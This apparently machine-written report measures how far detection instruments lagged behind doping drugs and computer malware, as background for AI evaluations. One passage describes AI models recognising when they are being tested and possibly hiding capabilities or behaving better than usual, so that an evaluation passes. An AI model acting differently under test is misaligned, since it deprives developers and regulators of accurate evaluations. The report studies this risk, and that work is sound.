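# How far monitoring instruments lag behind the technologies they watch

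## What a detection lag is and how to date one

A detection lag is the time from a capability's first real use to the first routine use of an instrument that can detect or measure it. A capability is anything new that a person or a machine can do, such as raising an athlete's endurance with an injected hormone or copying a program onto a stranger's computer. An instrument can be a urine test, a virus scanner or a register of financial trades. For an AI model, the usual instrument is an evaluation, a structured test of what the model can do or how it tends to behave. Developers and governments rely on evaluations when they decide whether a model is safe to release. Evaluations take time to build, so knowing how long past lags lasted helps in judging how early that work has to begin.

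### Five dates and an invented drug

The history of a technology and its monitoring instrument has five main dates. The first is when the capability comes into existence, such as when a chemist makes the molecule or a company trains the model. The second is when people put it to real use outside the laboratory. The third is when someone recognises the harm or misuse. The fourth is when a researcher demonstrates a working detection method, usually in a publication, and the fifth is when laboratories or agencies start to run that method routinely. The order can vary, because recognition sometimes comes only after a method has found the first cases.

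Suppose a drug goes on sale in 2000 and athletes start misusing it in 2002. A laboratory publishes a test in 2008, and anti-doping laboratories start using it routinely in 2010. The lag is six years if counted from first misuse to the published test, and ten if counted from first sale to routine testing. It is eight years both from sale to publication and from misuse to routine testing, but those are different periods.

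*The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) collected 23 papers that measured how long medical research takes to reach patients, and found few of them comparable. Three separate estimates came out at 17 years, a figure that people in the field often repeat, but the agreement was close to a coincidence because each estimate measured something different. One added up results for separate phases to cover the time from original research to implementation. Another measured the time from a drug's discovery to its sale, with 17 years at the top of the range. The third traced papers on newborn care back through four generations of citations, which took 17 years for three of the five advances it followed.

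Such choices affect any estimate that depends on the lag. Morris and colleagues report one calculation in which the health gains from British research on heart disease returned 9% a year, assuming a 17-year lag. The return would be 13% with a 10-year lag and 6% with a 25-year lag. Dating also matters in AI research. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that the median academic paper tested models 10.45 points behind the best one available on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that merges many benchmarks. Among papers that stated when they ran their tests, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

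Unless the text names other dates, every lag in the cases below runs from the first real use of a technology to the first routine use of the method that detects it. For the invented drug, that is 2002 to 2010, or eight years. "Real use" means the kind of use the instrument has to detect, so the lag for a doping test starts when the first athlete takes the drug, not when the first patient does. "Routine use" begins when the method is applied to ordinary samples, files or trades as standard practice, even if some laboratories do not have it yet.

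The other dates have drawbacks. Counting from when the capability first exists may include years when there was nothing in the outside world to detect. Counting from recognition makes the lag look shorter the longer officials fail to notice the misuse. A published method detects nothing until someone uses it. The convention also has a weakness, because first real use is often the worst documented of the five dates, especially when the users have something to hide. The date of recognition is still useful alongside it, since it separates the years when nobody was looking from the years when people looked but could not detect the misuse.

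### Method, deployment and coverage

The detection lag has two parts. The method lag ends when someone first demonstrates a working method, and the deployment lag runs from then until the method is in routine use. The invented drug has a method lag of six years and a deployment lag of two. Separating the two lags is useful because they have different remedies. More research money might have brought the 2008 publication forward, but it would have done little for a laboratory waiting for new equipment or a change in the rules.

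A common obstacle in the first part is the lack of a reference standard, a known sample of the thing to be detected, against which a laboratory builds and checks its test. A forensic chemist who finds an unfamiliar peak in a blood sample typically needs a purified specimen of the suspected drug before reporting a match. For new synthetic drugs, according to *U-47700 and Its Analogs*, a review of one family of opioids, such specimens can arrive long after the drug itself has appeared. There are partial substitutes. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) accredits the laboratories that test athletes, and WADA's *International Standard for Laboratories* also lets them identify a substance from a sample of known origin, for instance urine from a volunteer who took the drug under controlled conditions. (In medical diagnostics the same phrase has another meaning. There, as *Sensitivity, Specificity,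 and Predictive Values* explains, a reference standard is the best available judgement of who really has the disease.)

The same WADA document, in the version that takes effect on 1 January 2027, shows what happens during a deployment lag. WADA gives each new technical requirement an effective date, by which every accredited laboratory must have the procedure running. A laboratory may start earlier, and one that misses the deadline can lose the right to perform that analysis. But if a new requirement lowers the limit for a positive result, laboratories must judge any sample from before the effective date by the old limit, so they can detect a trace of the drug and still have to report a negative finding.

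Coverage is the share of the relevant substances, programs, trades or behaviours that the instruments in use can detect, and neither part of the lag measures it. If chemists sell ten variants of the invented drug and the 2010 test detects three of them, the detection lag for the original is over but coverage is 30%. New variants can then lower coverage even if the test stays the same. For AI systems, part of the gap in coverage may be impossible for any test before release to close. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI agents that rely on outdated information, a fault that may show up only in real use.

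### Why a test that exists may catch few cases

A test can miss most users of a substance even when it covers that substance. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test flags, and specificity is the share of innocent cases that it clears. The detection window, which is the period after an event during which a test can still find traces of it, also matters. *Detection of drugs of abuse* (Eliw, Alhefeiti and colleagues, 2026) gives windows of hours to two days for blood, one to three days for urine (longer in chronic users) and weeks to months for hair. Hair tests cannot reveal recent use, however.

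*Anti-Doping Systems in Sports are Doomed to Fail* (Hermann and Henneberg, 2014) treats a sensitivity of 40% and a detection window of 48 hours as common values for doping tests. The table applies them to 7,000 invented athletes, each of whom gives one sample at a random moment. One athlete in ten takes the drug once a week. Since 48 hours is two-sevenths of a week, 200 of these 700 users carry traces of the drug when sampled. The test has a specificity of 99%, so one trace-free sample in a hundred produces a false alarm.

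| Athletes | Number | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Take the drug, traces present | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Take the drug, traces gone | 500 | 5 | 495 |
| Do not take the drug | 6,300 | 63 | 6,237 |
| All | 7,000 | 148 | 6,852 |

The test flags 85 of the 700 users, about 12%, including five by accident. It misses the other 615, most of them (495) because the drug had already left their bodies. Even with twice the sensitivity, the test would miss about three in four users.

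Although the false-positive rate looks low, 63 of the 148 positives come from athletes who took nothing. A positive result is less reliable when doping is rarer, and *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* makes the same point about disease. If only 1% of the athletes took the drug, the same test would give about 78 positives, and only eight or nine would come from users. Anti-doping laboratories therefore run a separate confirmation procedure on a suspicious sample before reporting it.

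Repeated testing improves the odds, though by how much is easy to get wrong. Hermann and Henneberg multiply four quantities,

P = W × S × D × T,

where W is the window as a fraction of a week, S the sensitivity, D how continuously the athlete dopes and T the chance that a test falls in a given week. With W = 0.286, S = 0.4, D = 1 and T = 0.25 they get 2.9%, which they describe as the chance of detection in a single test. They then multiply by twelve tests a year and arrive at about a third. But the 2.9% already includes the one-in-four chance of a test in that week, so the frequency of testing enters the sum twice. Given that a test takes place, the chance is W × S, or about 11%. Twelve independent tests at random moments would catch 1 − 0.886¹², or roughly 77%, of weekly users within a year.

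That corrected figure is probably too favourable to real testing programmes. It assumes that athletes cannot guess when they will be tested, and that each test has an independent chance of catching a user. If a user's dose is too small for the method to detect, every test will miss it. *The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior* (Westmattelmann, Sprenger and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of positive results in sport at around 0.7% to 1.2%, and most estimates of actual doping at between 5% and 18%. The two figures are not fully comparable, since someone who doped in March may be clean in June. Deterrence can also keep the rate of positives low, but it would reduce the number of users too, so it does not explain the gap between users and positives.

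One remedy for a late detection method is retrospective testing, which applies the method to older samples or records. WADA's rules allow samples to be stored for up to ten years. A lab could therefore use a 2010 test on a sample from 2002, and the athlete might lose a medal. The detection lag is still eight years, because the drug worked during that time and nobody could prove its use.

All of this assumes that a technology behaves the same way under test as it would otherwise. Test recognition is a technology's ability to tell that it is being tested and to behave differently. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, the possession of a capability, from performance, its successful display. Evaluations measure only performance, so a model that recognises a test could hide a skill or behave better than usual. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and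 colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a mix of transcripts from evaluations and real use, and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The study did not measure how often models raise the question themselves or act on the answer, so it shows that test recognition could distort results but not by how much.

A detection lag is also harder to date when the technology being monitored can recognise a test. An agency may run a test every day for years on one that has learned to pass it. Because the test cannot detect the behaviour in question, the lag continues until another instrument can.

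### Negative lags and unfinished ones

A detection lag can be negative. If laboratories had run a suitable test since 1998, the misuse that began in 2002 would have a lag of minus four years. This can happen because someone foresaw the capability and prepared for it, or because an instrument built for another purpose happens to detect it. A negative lag means only that a capable instrument was already running on the first day, and doesn't guarantee good coverage or sensitivity.

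Other lags have not ended. Suppose that athletes have misused a second drug since 2015 and that no laboratory can detect it in December 2026. The lag is then at least 11 years, but its full length is unknown. Such a case is called censored, a term from medical statistics. *Survival Analysis Part I* points out that when patients are still alive at the end of a study, their recorded survival times understate the true ones. Leaving censored cases out would understate the average lag even more, because the longest lags are the most likely to be still running. Capabilities in use today that nobody has noticed cannot be counted at all.

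An uncertain start date needs similar care. If the evidence places the first misuse between 2001 and 2003, and routine testing began in 2010, the lag is seven to nine years.

### The choice of cases

Six histories follow: doping in sport, malicious software, financial derivatives, pesticide residues, diesel cars that recognised the emissions test, and nuclear explosions. They differ in whether the watched party adapts, how far the maker helps, and whether monitors prepared in advance. Dopers and malware authors change their methods to get past tests, while pesticide residues can't adapt. A company that sells a legal product can hand over a pure sample or records, but a malware author has every reason not to. The report includes the nuclear case because a detection network was in place before the first foreign bomb exploded.

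We can compare the circumstances of the six cases and then compare the much shorter record of AI evaluation with them. We cannot use the cases to estimate an average lag for technology in general, because they were picked for their contrasts.

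## Doping tests: EPO, its successors and stored samples

### Anabolic steroids and testosterone

Anabolic steroids are synthetic relatives of the male sex hormone testosterone, and athletes have taken them to build muscle since the 1950s. Fitch (2008), in *Androgenic-anabolic steroids and the Olympic Games*, repeats the usual account, in which a Russian official told the American doctor John Ziegler at the 1954 world weightlifting championships that Soviet lifters were taking testosterone. Ziegler tried it on lifters at a gymnasium in Pennsylvania, and in 1958 switched to a new steroid, Dianabol. The 1954 conversation is hearsay, but Fitch considers it clear that some athletes took steroids at the 1960 Rome Olympics.

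Officials at the 1972 Munich Olympics ran more than 2,000 drug tests, all for stimulants and narcotics, but had no test for steroids. According to *Geneticizing Ethnicity and Diet*, an article on the social effects of anti-doping science, the president of the International Olympic Committee (IOC) had asked its medical commission for one in 1971. By 1974, Raymond Brooks and colleagues at St Thomas' Hospital Medical School in London had a method that used a radioimmunoassay, in which steroid from the athlete's sample competes with radioactively labelled steroid to bind to an antibody. The more steroid the sample contains, the less radioactivity stays on the antibody. A news dispatch reprinted in Muscular Development's *Ramblin' Thru Muscledom* (1974) reported that the research took three years and that one operator could test about 100 samples in three days.

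The IOC banned steroids in 1974 and first tested for them at the Montreal Games in 1976, where it disqualified eight athletes. Fitch counts seven weightlifters and one field athlete among them, while the International Weightlifting Federation (2025) counts eight weightlifters.

The detection lag for steroids is about 22 years if counted from 1954, or 16 if counted from the better-documented use in Rome. Brooks's research accounts for only three of those years. Newspapers had been writing about steroids in sport since 1960, so about a decade passed between public recognition of the problem and the start of work on a test. The test was only a partial solution because athletes take steroids mainly in training and keep much of the benefit after they stop. Testing on the day of the event missed anyone who had stopped early enough.

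Testosterone itself was harder to detect because the body makes it, so finding it in urine proves nothing. Manfred Donike, a biochemist in Cologne, instead measured its ratio to epitestosterone, a near-identical molecule with no known function. The ratio is about 1 in normal men, according to Hatton's *Detecting the abuse of testosterone and its precursors in sports urine tests* (2006), and it rises for a time after a dose of testosterone. Donike worked out the ratio from 2,700 urine samples, including spare ones from the 1980 Moscow Olympics, where no athlete had tested positive. He proposed a limit of 3, but a limit of 6 took effect in 1983. A later doctoral thesis reported that 7.1% of the women's samples from Moscow exceeded it.

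The ratio produced both false positives and false negatives. In 1984 the IOC disqualified a Japanese volleyball player whose ratio later proved to be naturally high. Of 8,946 samples, a laboratory in Stockholm investigated 28 with a ratio above 6 and could confirm doping in only one. East Germany, which ran a state doping programme from 1965 to 1989, gave its athletes epitestosterone to bring the ratio back under the limit. The head of the country's doping laboratory, who sat on the IOC's medical commission from 1981 to 1989, had studied the test within a year of its introduction.

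WADA lowered the limit to 4 in 2005, but Fitch reports that the change had little success. Among Australian athletes, the number of cases needing further investigation more than tripled, but none of the athletes with a ratio between 4 and 6 turned out to have taken testosterone.

Carbon isotopes provided more direct evidence. Manufacturers make testosterone from plant material, which contains slightly less of the heavy isotope carbon-13 than the body's own hormone. A laboratory burns the purified steroid to carbon dioxide, measures the ratio of carbon-13 to carbon-12, and compares it with the ratio in another steroid from the same urine sample, one that the drug does not affect. A difference of three parts per thousand or more points to doping. The IOC accepted the method in 1999, and a wrestler at Athens in 2004 became the first Olympic competitor to lose a result because of it. If the story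 about 1954 is true, the ratio test lagged testosterone use by 29 years and the isotope test by about 45.

Even with these tests in place, a new steroid could go undetected. In 2003 Don Catlin's laboratory in Los Angeles received a used syringe with traces of tetrahydrogestrinone (THG), a steroid that no company had ever sold. Catlin identified the residue, made more of it and developed a test. A runner who won five medals at the 2000 Sydney Olympics later admitted that she had taken designer steroids since 1999, which suggests a lag of about four years. The lag ended because the syringe supplied the missing reference standard, and it might have lasted much longer if no one had sent it.

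### EPO and the years without a test

Erythropoietin (EPO) is a hormone that stimulates the bone marrow to produce red blood cells, which carry oxygen to the muscles. Drug companies learned to make it in cell cultures, as recombinant EPO, for patients whose failing kidneys no longer produced enough. A typical course raises maximal oxygen uptake by about 6%, according to Schumacher (2016), in *Doping and anti-doping in cycling*, while less than 1% often separates first from tenth place in elite sport. Riders believed that EPO helped them. Heuberger (2019), in *The clinical pharmacology of performance enhancement and doping detection in sports*, accepts that it improves maximal performance but finds no clear proof that it improves actual endurance performance.

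American regulators approved recombinant EPO on 1 June 1989, and Leff, a reporter for the biotechnology newsletter BioWorld Today, wrote that it had gone on sale in Europe several years before. Play the Game's *Blood is thicker* (2001) reports that Jim Stray-Gundersen, a doctor who worked with the American cross-country ski team, warned in 1988 that endurance athletes were already using it. The IOC banned EPO in 1990, before there was a test for it. It had apparently waited for a test before banning steroids, a delay that Fitch considers a mistake in hindsight. Recognition was therefore much faster for EPO than for steroids, and almost all of the later lag came from the difficulty of detecting it.

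In the meantime, sports federations measured the drug's effect on the blood. The ski federation started blood tests in 1989 and set upper limits for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen. The International Cycling Union (UCI) followed in 1997 with a limit on haematocrit, the percentage of the blood made up of red cells. A man above 50% or a woman above 47% had to stop racing for 14 days, officially for health reasons. Schumacher reports that team doctors had chosen the rule by a show of hands.

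About 2.5% of healthy men have a haematocrit above 50%. A field of 189 riders, the number who started the 1998 Tour de France, would therefore include four or five men who exceeded the 50% limit without taking anything. But a rider with a natural value of 43% could take EPO until he reached 49% and still start. The limit probably curbed the most dangerous use, since there had been reports of values around 60%, but riders could also use it to judge how much EPO they could take without being stopped from racing.

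Police exposed the scale of EPO use in 1998. Officers found a large supply of drugs in a team car at the start of the Tour de France, and further searches and confessions followed. Fewer than 100 riders finished the race.

### Separating the two forms by electric charge

Natural and recombinant EPO have the same protein chain, but the cells that produce them attach slightly different sugars to it, which gives the molecules different electric charges. In 1995 a Swedish team published a urine test based on this difference, but the procedure was impractical for laboratories that had to screen many samples.

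Françoise Lasne and Jacques de Ceaurriz, of the French national anti-doping laboratory, published a workable urine test for recombinant EPO in June 2000. The laboratory first concentrates the urine, because it contains very little EPO. It then puts the concentrate on a gel whose acidity changes gradually from one end to the other, and applies an electric field. Each variant of the hormone moves through the gel and stops at the acidity where its charges cancel out. Natural EPO forms a series of bands towards the acidic end, while the bands of recombinant EPO lie closer to the other end. Finally, antibodies that bind to EPO make its bands visible among the other proteins. Lasne told Leff that the technique, isoelectric focusing, was well known and that only the procedure was new.

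The French laboratory still had 102 frozen urine samples from the 1998 Tour. An ordinary assay, which measures the amount of EPO but not its source, showed levels above the normal range in 28 of them. The researchers ran the new test on the 14 samples with the highest levels, and all 14 showed the recombinant pattern. This was strong evidence that the method worked on the urine of real competitors. The results cannot be used to estimate what share of the riders took EPO, because the researchers ran the new test only on the most suspicious samples.

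The method lag ended in 1995, seven years after the warning about skiers, if a proof of principle is enough, or in 2000, after 12 years, if the method has to be fit for screening. The deployment lag is no easier to date. Arne Ljungqvist, the medical chief of the world athletics federation, had said in 1999 that no EPO test could be ready for the Sydney Olympics, since a new test normally needed publication in a reviewed journal and confirmation by a second laboratory. The IOC instead called together an expert panel, which in the summer of 2000 accepted the French urine test, but only in combination with an Australian blood test for signs of current or very recent EPO use. The panel rejected a second Australian blood test, which could detect use for up to three weeks after an athlete had stopped. The IOC let athletes get the impression from press reports that it would use this longer-range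 test, hoping they would stop taking EPO early.

Nine athletes in Sydney had suspicious blood results, but none of the urine tests was positive and the IOC punished nobody. The UCI began to use the urine test on its own in 2001, and a Danish rider successfully challenged one of its first positives. That summer the athletics federation had to drop a case against a Russian runner, partly because French officials had taken only urine from her and the urine test was not yet approved for use on its own. Schumacher says the test became operational in 2003. The full detection lag for EPO is therefore 12 to 15 years, depending on whether routine use is counted from Sydney or from when a urine result was accepted without a blood test.

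The urine test changed what riders did, though not always as its developers wanted. Schumacher describes an analysis of reticulocytes (young red cells) in ten years of official blood tests in cycling. Before the urine test, many riders had high counts, a sign of continuing EPO use. Afterwards, unusually low counts became common, as happens when someone has recently stopped taking EPO and their body has cut its own production of red cells. Riders had apparently learned to stop before the races at which they expected a test.

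Heuberger and colleagues tested how often urine analysis detects EPO use. They gave 48 trained cyclists weekly injections of either EPO or a placebo for eight weeks, and an accredited laboratory in Ghent analysed the urine without knowing who had received what. Isoelectric focusing flagged 58.6% of the samples from EPO users, and a newer method, which separates the molecules by size, flagged 63.8%. The comparison may slightly understate how well isoelectric focusing works, because the Ghent laboratory did not routinely use it. With the newer method, the laboratory caught nearly every user three to six days after an injection, about half after seven days, 18% after 12 days and none after 13. Red blood cells live for around 120 days, so the benefit of an injection lasts much longer than the period in which the test can detect it.

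### The athlete biological passport

Since 2008, cycling has also used the athlete biological passport, a record of an athlete's blood values over time. Software calculates the expected range for each new value, at first from data on the general population and then increasingly from the athlete's own earlier samples. A rider with a naturally high haematocrit therefore gets a range that suits him, which removes the main injustice of the 50% rule. If a value falls outside the range, an expert reviews the profile without knowing whose it is. The authorities open a case only if two more experts independently agree that doping is the likely cause and the athlete has no convincing explanation. The first convictions based on blood profiles alone came in 2010.

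Heuberger and colleagues also tested an imitation of the passport, because they could not obtain WADA's software. The reviewers flagged 21 of the 23 EPO users (91.3%). Among the 24 cyclists on placebo, one reviewer raised no false alarms and the other raised one. This was much better than either urine test, but the conditions were favourable because the researchers took blood at regular intervals during a course of fairly large doses. Testers in the field do not know when a rider injects, and a rider who takes smaller doses changes his blood values less.

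According to Schumacher, positive results from conventional EPO tests rose by 400% after the passport's introduction, because officials could use suspicious profiles to decide whom to test and when. He also reports that the high and low reticulocyte counts have nearly disappeared, and concludes that doping in cycling has fallen massively. The records are good evidence that heavy EPO use has declined, but weaker evidence about small doses, since a rider who kept his profile normal would not stand out.

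The athlete biological passport was introduced about 20 years after the first reports of EPO use. It can already be in place when newer drugs with the same effect appear, because it does not require a separate test for each substance.

### CERA and the two readings of its lag

CERA, which the Swiss company Roche sells as Mircera, is a form of EPO with a long polymer chain attached. The chain slows the drug's removal from the body, giving it a half-life of about 133 hours, compared with 4 to 12 for ordinary EPO, so kidney patients need fewer injections. Cyclingnews' *Manufacturer helped WADA with CERA test* quotes a Roche spokeswoman as saying that the company had worked with WADA since 2004, when CERA was still in clinical development, and had sent it data and samples. The European Union approved the drug in July 2007. In July 2008 the Tour de France expelled the Italian rider Riccardo Riccò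 after he tested positive for it.

Anti-doping officials presented the case as proof that testing had got ahead of doping. A WADA spokesman said the agency had received the molecule well in advance. Kolliari-Turner, Lima and colleagues also write in *Analysis of Anti-Doping Rule Violations that have impacted medal results* that a test was ready before the drug reached the market. The manager of one cycling team said it was like having had an EPO test in 1990.

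Stokes (2008), in *CERA's shadow casts doubt*, called such statements naïve at best. CERA had been on sale for almost a year before anyone was caught using it, so riders could have used it at the 2007 Tour of Spain and the world championships that autumn. When he wrote, no laboratory had tested samples from before the summer of 2008 for CERA. Many of those samples may already have been gone, since the rules required laboratories to keep urine for only three months.

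Both accounts fit the dates, because the officials were describing the method and Stokes was describing its use. The method lag was probably close to zero. Isoelectric focusing could already tell CERA from natural EPO, but CERA is such a large molecule that very little of it passes into urine. According to German Sport University Cologne's *CERA (Mircera®)*, urine was enough to detect it in only one rider at the 2008 Tour. Laboratories could confirm three other cases only months later, with an improved blood analysis. In early 2009, the IOC had laboratories test stored blood from the Beijing Olympics. Kolliari-Turner and colleagues count six athletes caught this way, and the university in Cologne counts five.

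If riders began to take CERA when it went on sale, the detection lag was between one year and about 18 months. It would be longer if some had obtained the drug earlier. A Spanish newspaper had listed CERA among the drugs that police seized from a doctor in May 2006, but Stokes could not confirm the report, and Roche said it did not believe that any athlete had access to the drug before it was approved. Even so, the lag was far shorter than the 12 to 15 years for EPO. Roche's samples helped to shorten it, as did the working EPO test that laboratories could already adapt.

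### Growth hormone

A new test can have little effect if its detection window is short, as happened with growth hormone. The IOC banned the hormone in 1989, and laboratories first tested for it at the Athens Olympics in 2004. The body releases several forms of the hormone, while the manufactured drug contains only one. An injection therefore changes the proportions in the blood, but only for a day or two. Laboratories analysed more than 1,000 samples before they reported the first positive result in 2010.

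By the convention used here, the lag for growth hormone ended in 2004, at least 15 years after the misuse began, but the test caught nobody for another six years. The negative results could have meant that few athletes used the hormone, or equally that users stopped two or three days before they expected a test.

### What stored Olympic samples have revealed

The IOC has kept all samples from the Summer Olympics since 2004 for retrospective testing. The time limit for retesting was originally eight years and is ten for samples from 2015 onwards. Kolliari-Turner and colleagues collected every doping violation known to have affected a medal at the Summer Games from 1968 to 2012. They found 134 affected medals, counting each team medal once. The table groups them by how the violation came to light.

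| Games | Found during the Games | Found by IOC retests | Earlier violation, found later | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1968–1996 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Sydney 2000 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 14 |
| Athens 2004 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| Beijing 2008 | 4 | 43 | 3 | 50 |
| London 2012 | 2 | 28 | 10 | 40 |
| All | 35 | 76 | 23 | 134 |

Testing during the Games identified only 26% of the affected medals, and the authorities identified the other 74% afterwards. For medals affected by the retests, the announcement came on average 6.8 years after the Games. The IOC had not kept samples from before 2000 that could be retested, so the low totals for that period do not show that those Games were cleaner. The 74% also depends on the IOC's choice of successful athletes and high-risk sports for retesting. Still, testing during the Beijing and London Games exposed only six of the 90 medals now known to be affected.

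Most of these cases involved old drugs. The retests most often found dehydrochloromethyltestosterone, or Oral-Turinabol, an East German steroid that dates from 1965. Laboratories had been able to detect steroids for decades, but athletes knew roughly how long before a competition they had to stop taking them. Around 2012, chemists discovered breakdown products that stay in the urine for much longer. Testing for these widened the detection window, including for samples already in the freezer.

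The programme to retest samples from London ended in 2020, although legal proceedings continued. According to the International Testing Agency, which now runs anti-doping work at the Olympics, laboratories reanalysed 2,727 samples and found 73 violations, or 2.7%. The IOC withdrew 31 medals. Storing samples was supposed to deter doping as well as expose it, but Kolliari-Turner and colleagues doubt that it deterred enough. Athletes had known about the stored samples since 2004, and retests had already caught two medallists from Beijing, yet many of the medallists in London doped anyway.

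Retests of samples from Rio 2016 have produced far fewer cases. In January 2026, with the programme nearly complete, the International Testing Agency (2026) reported ten positives. Athletes may have doped less, or there may have been less left to find because laboratories could already look for long-lived steroid traces during the Games. In October 2026, a court confirmed a violation by a wrestler from Belarus, ten years after he competed, and disqualified his results from Rio (International Testing Agency, *The ITA acknowledges CAS ADD decision disqualifying results of wrestler Soslan Daurov*).

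### Positive tests and the true amount of doping

At the Paris Olympics in 2024, 4,150 athletes gave samples and five, or about one in 800, tested positive, according to francetvinfo.fr's *Paris 2024 : 39% des sportifs ont été contrôlés pendant les Jeux olympiques* (2024). Tests for EPO and related drugs also rarely come back positive. Heuberger cites WADA figures for 2012 to 2017 showing positive results in 305 of 200,451 urine samples (0.15%) and 61 of 12,966 blood samples (just under 0.5%).

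Surveys give much higher estimates of doping than drug tests do. In the best-known survey, Ulrich and colleagues (2018) questioned more than 2,000 athletes at the 2011 world athletics championships and the 2011 Pan-Arab Games. They estimated that 43.6% of athletes at the championships and 57.1% at the Pan-Arab Games had doped in the previous year. At the same events, 0.5% and 3.6% of drug tests, respectively, were positive.

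The survey protected its respondents by means of chance. Each athlete thought of a person whose birthday they knew. If it fell in the first ten days of a month, they answered a harmless question, namely whether it was in the first half of the year. Otherwise they answered the question about doping. The researchers saw only a yes or a no, and could not tell which question it belonged to. About a third of the athletes got the harmless question, and about half of those should say yes. If π is the share of athletes who doped, the expected share of yes answers is

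P(yes) = 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × π.

An estimate of 43.6% therefore corresponds to about 46% of athletes answering yes.

The main objection is that athletes may not have followed these instructions, particularly if they were in a hurry or answering in a foreign language. If only 20% had doped, honest answers would produce 30% yes. Raising this to 46% would require nearly four in five athletes to answer at random, which is hard to believe. But the figure would also reach 46% if a little over one in five pressed "yes" whatever the question, which is less far-fetched. In 2022 Petróczi, one of the survey's authors, published results with other colleagues from a different indirect method used at the same two events. It gave much lower estimates.

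The exact figures from 2011 are therefore doubtful, and two events cannot represent all of sport. But even if only 1% of athletes doped, that would be about eight times the share who tested positive in Paris. Part of any such gap would exist because a survey covers a whole year, while a drug test covers only the last few days or weeks. The retests suggest that missed cases also contribute, since laboratories had originally reported those samples as negative.

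### Gene doping and an athlete's own blood

Gene doping would mean giving an athlete extra genetic material, such as a second EPO gene, so that the body produces more of the hormone. Sports authorities banned it in 2003, and researchers developed tests before anyone had documented a case. The natural EPO gene contains stretches that do not code for the protein, and the versions made for gene transfer usually leave them out. One type of test therefore searches the DNA in a blood sample for places where the coding parts join directly. Such a test detects only the genes that its designers thought of. The tests may have preceded the first use of gene doping, which would make the lag negative, but nobody can measure the lag until a first user is found.

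In a blood transfusion, an athlete has blood removed, stores the red cells, and gets them back shortly before a race. Play the Game reports that suspicions arose at the 1972 Munich Olympics and that every documented case up to 2001 came to light through a confession. One runner at the 1984 Olympics had been taking a steroid when doctors drew his blood. The stored blood still contained the steroid when he received it back before his race, so he tested positive for the drug, but no test could have detected the transfusion.

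The IOC banned transfusions in 1985. Laboratories have been able to recognise another person's blood since 2004, because its cells carry different surface markers. An athlete's own reinfused cells have the same markers as the rest of their blood and introduce no foreign substance. The biological passport can detect the effects on haemoglobin and reticulocytes if the transfusion is large enough and an official takes blood at the right time. By the mid-2020s no direct test for transfusions of an athlete's own blood was in routine use, so the lag, counted from the runner in 1984, had reached at least 40 years.

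## Malware detection: from the first PC viruses to hidden attacks

Malware is software that acts on a computer without the owner's consent, for instance to steal files or spread itself. Malware writers react to detection much as dopers do, but altering a program is far cheaper than developing a drug, so each new piece of malware can start a new lag. The lags vary enormously. A program that infects thousands of machines is likely to reach someone who can analyse it, but one written for a single target may run for years before any outsider sees a copy.

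### The first viruses

*Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. Hobbyists had written such programs for the Apple II as early as 1980. In November 1983, Fred Cohen, then a graduate student at the University of Southern California, conceived an experimental virus for a weekly computer security seminar, and his adviser, Len Adleman, suggested the name "virus".

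The virus took eight hours to write. Cohen hid it in a new graphics program and announced the program on the bulletin board of a shared university computer. The virus had the access rights of whoever ran the infected program, so it could pass from one user's files to another's. In each of five trials Cohen gained full control of the machine within an hour, once in under five minutes. Each infection took less than half a second, and nobody noticed the delay.

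Cohen had planned to make the system keep records that could help trace a virus, but the administrators banned all further security experiments after hearing his results. None of the systems he examined recorded who owned a program that another user was running, and he thought that even the simplest virus would be almost impossible to detect without such a record. Researchers had recognised the threat about two years before ordinary PC users faced it, but this early warning did not lead to a monitoring instrument.

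Brain, the first virus to spread widely among IBM-compatible personal computers, appeared in 1986 and travelled on floppy disks. By the late 1980s several companies were selling antivirus programs. The detection lag for PC viruses was therefore roughly one to three years, much shorter than for steroids or EPO. Anyone with an infected disk had a sample, and a programmer could examine it without a laboratory.

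### Why no program can detect every virus

Cohen had also proved by contradiction, in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), that no detector could ever be perfect.

Suppose that someone has written a perfect detector, D. It accepts any program as input, always finishes, and correctly answers whether that program is a virus. An attacker can then write a program C that contains a copy of D and applies it to C's own code:

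- If D answers that C is a virus, C does nothing further.
- If D answers that C is not a virus, C infects another program.

If the detector D classifies the program C as a virus, C never infects anything, so it is not a virus and D is wrong. If D classifies C as not a virus, C infects another program, so it is a virus and D is wrong again. D has no other possible answer, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

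Cohen used the same argument to show that no program can always tell whether two pieces of code are variants of the same virus. Detectors that watch what programs do, instead of reading their code, face the same problem. A compiler, the tool that turns a programmer's text into a runnable program, can compile a new version of itself. By Cohen's definition that makes it a virus, although its behaviour is legitimate. A behavioural detector would have to determine which inputs make the compiler do harm, which is the original problem again.

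The proof rules out a detector that is right about every possible program, but it sets no minimum for how often a detector must be wrong about the programs people actually use. A detector that flagged every program would have a sensitivity of 100%, but it would be useless because its specificity would be zero. C also defeats only D, the detector it was built around, so D's makers could release a new version that recognises C. Cohen pointed out that one can build a scheme to detect any particular virus, and a virus to get past any particular scheme.

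That reassurance holds for viruses with a fixed form. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) discusses Cohen's result alongside a second one, that undetectable viruses exist. These viruses can rewrite themselves to include any detector used on them, and no detector can identify all their forms without error. This result, too, rules out only error-free detection, so a company that accepts some false alarms and some misses can still sell a useful product.

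The alternative to detecting infection is preventing it. Cohen noted that a virus cannot leave a computer that shares nothing with others. He considered complete isolation the only provably safe policy, but thought it unacceptable to anyone who wanted to benefit from other people's work.

### Signatures, and viruses that changed themselves

Cohen's example virus placed the number 1234567 at the start of every program it infected, to avoid infecting the same one twice. A scanner could look for that number in the first line of each program and refuse to run those that had it. But an attacker who learned of the scanner could evade it by changing the number to 123456.

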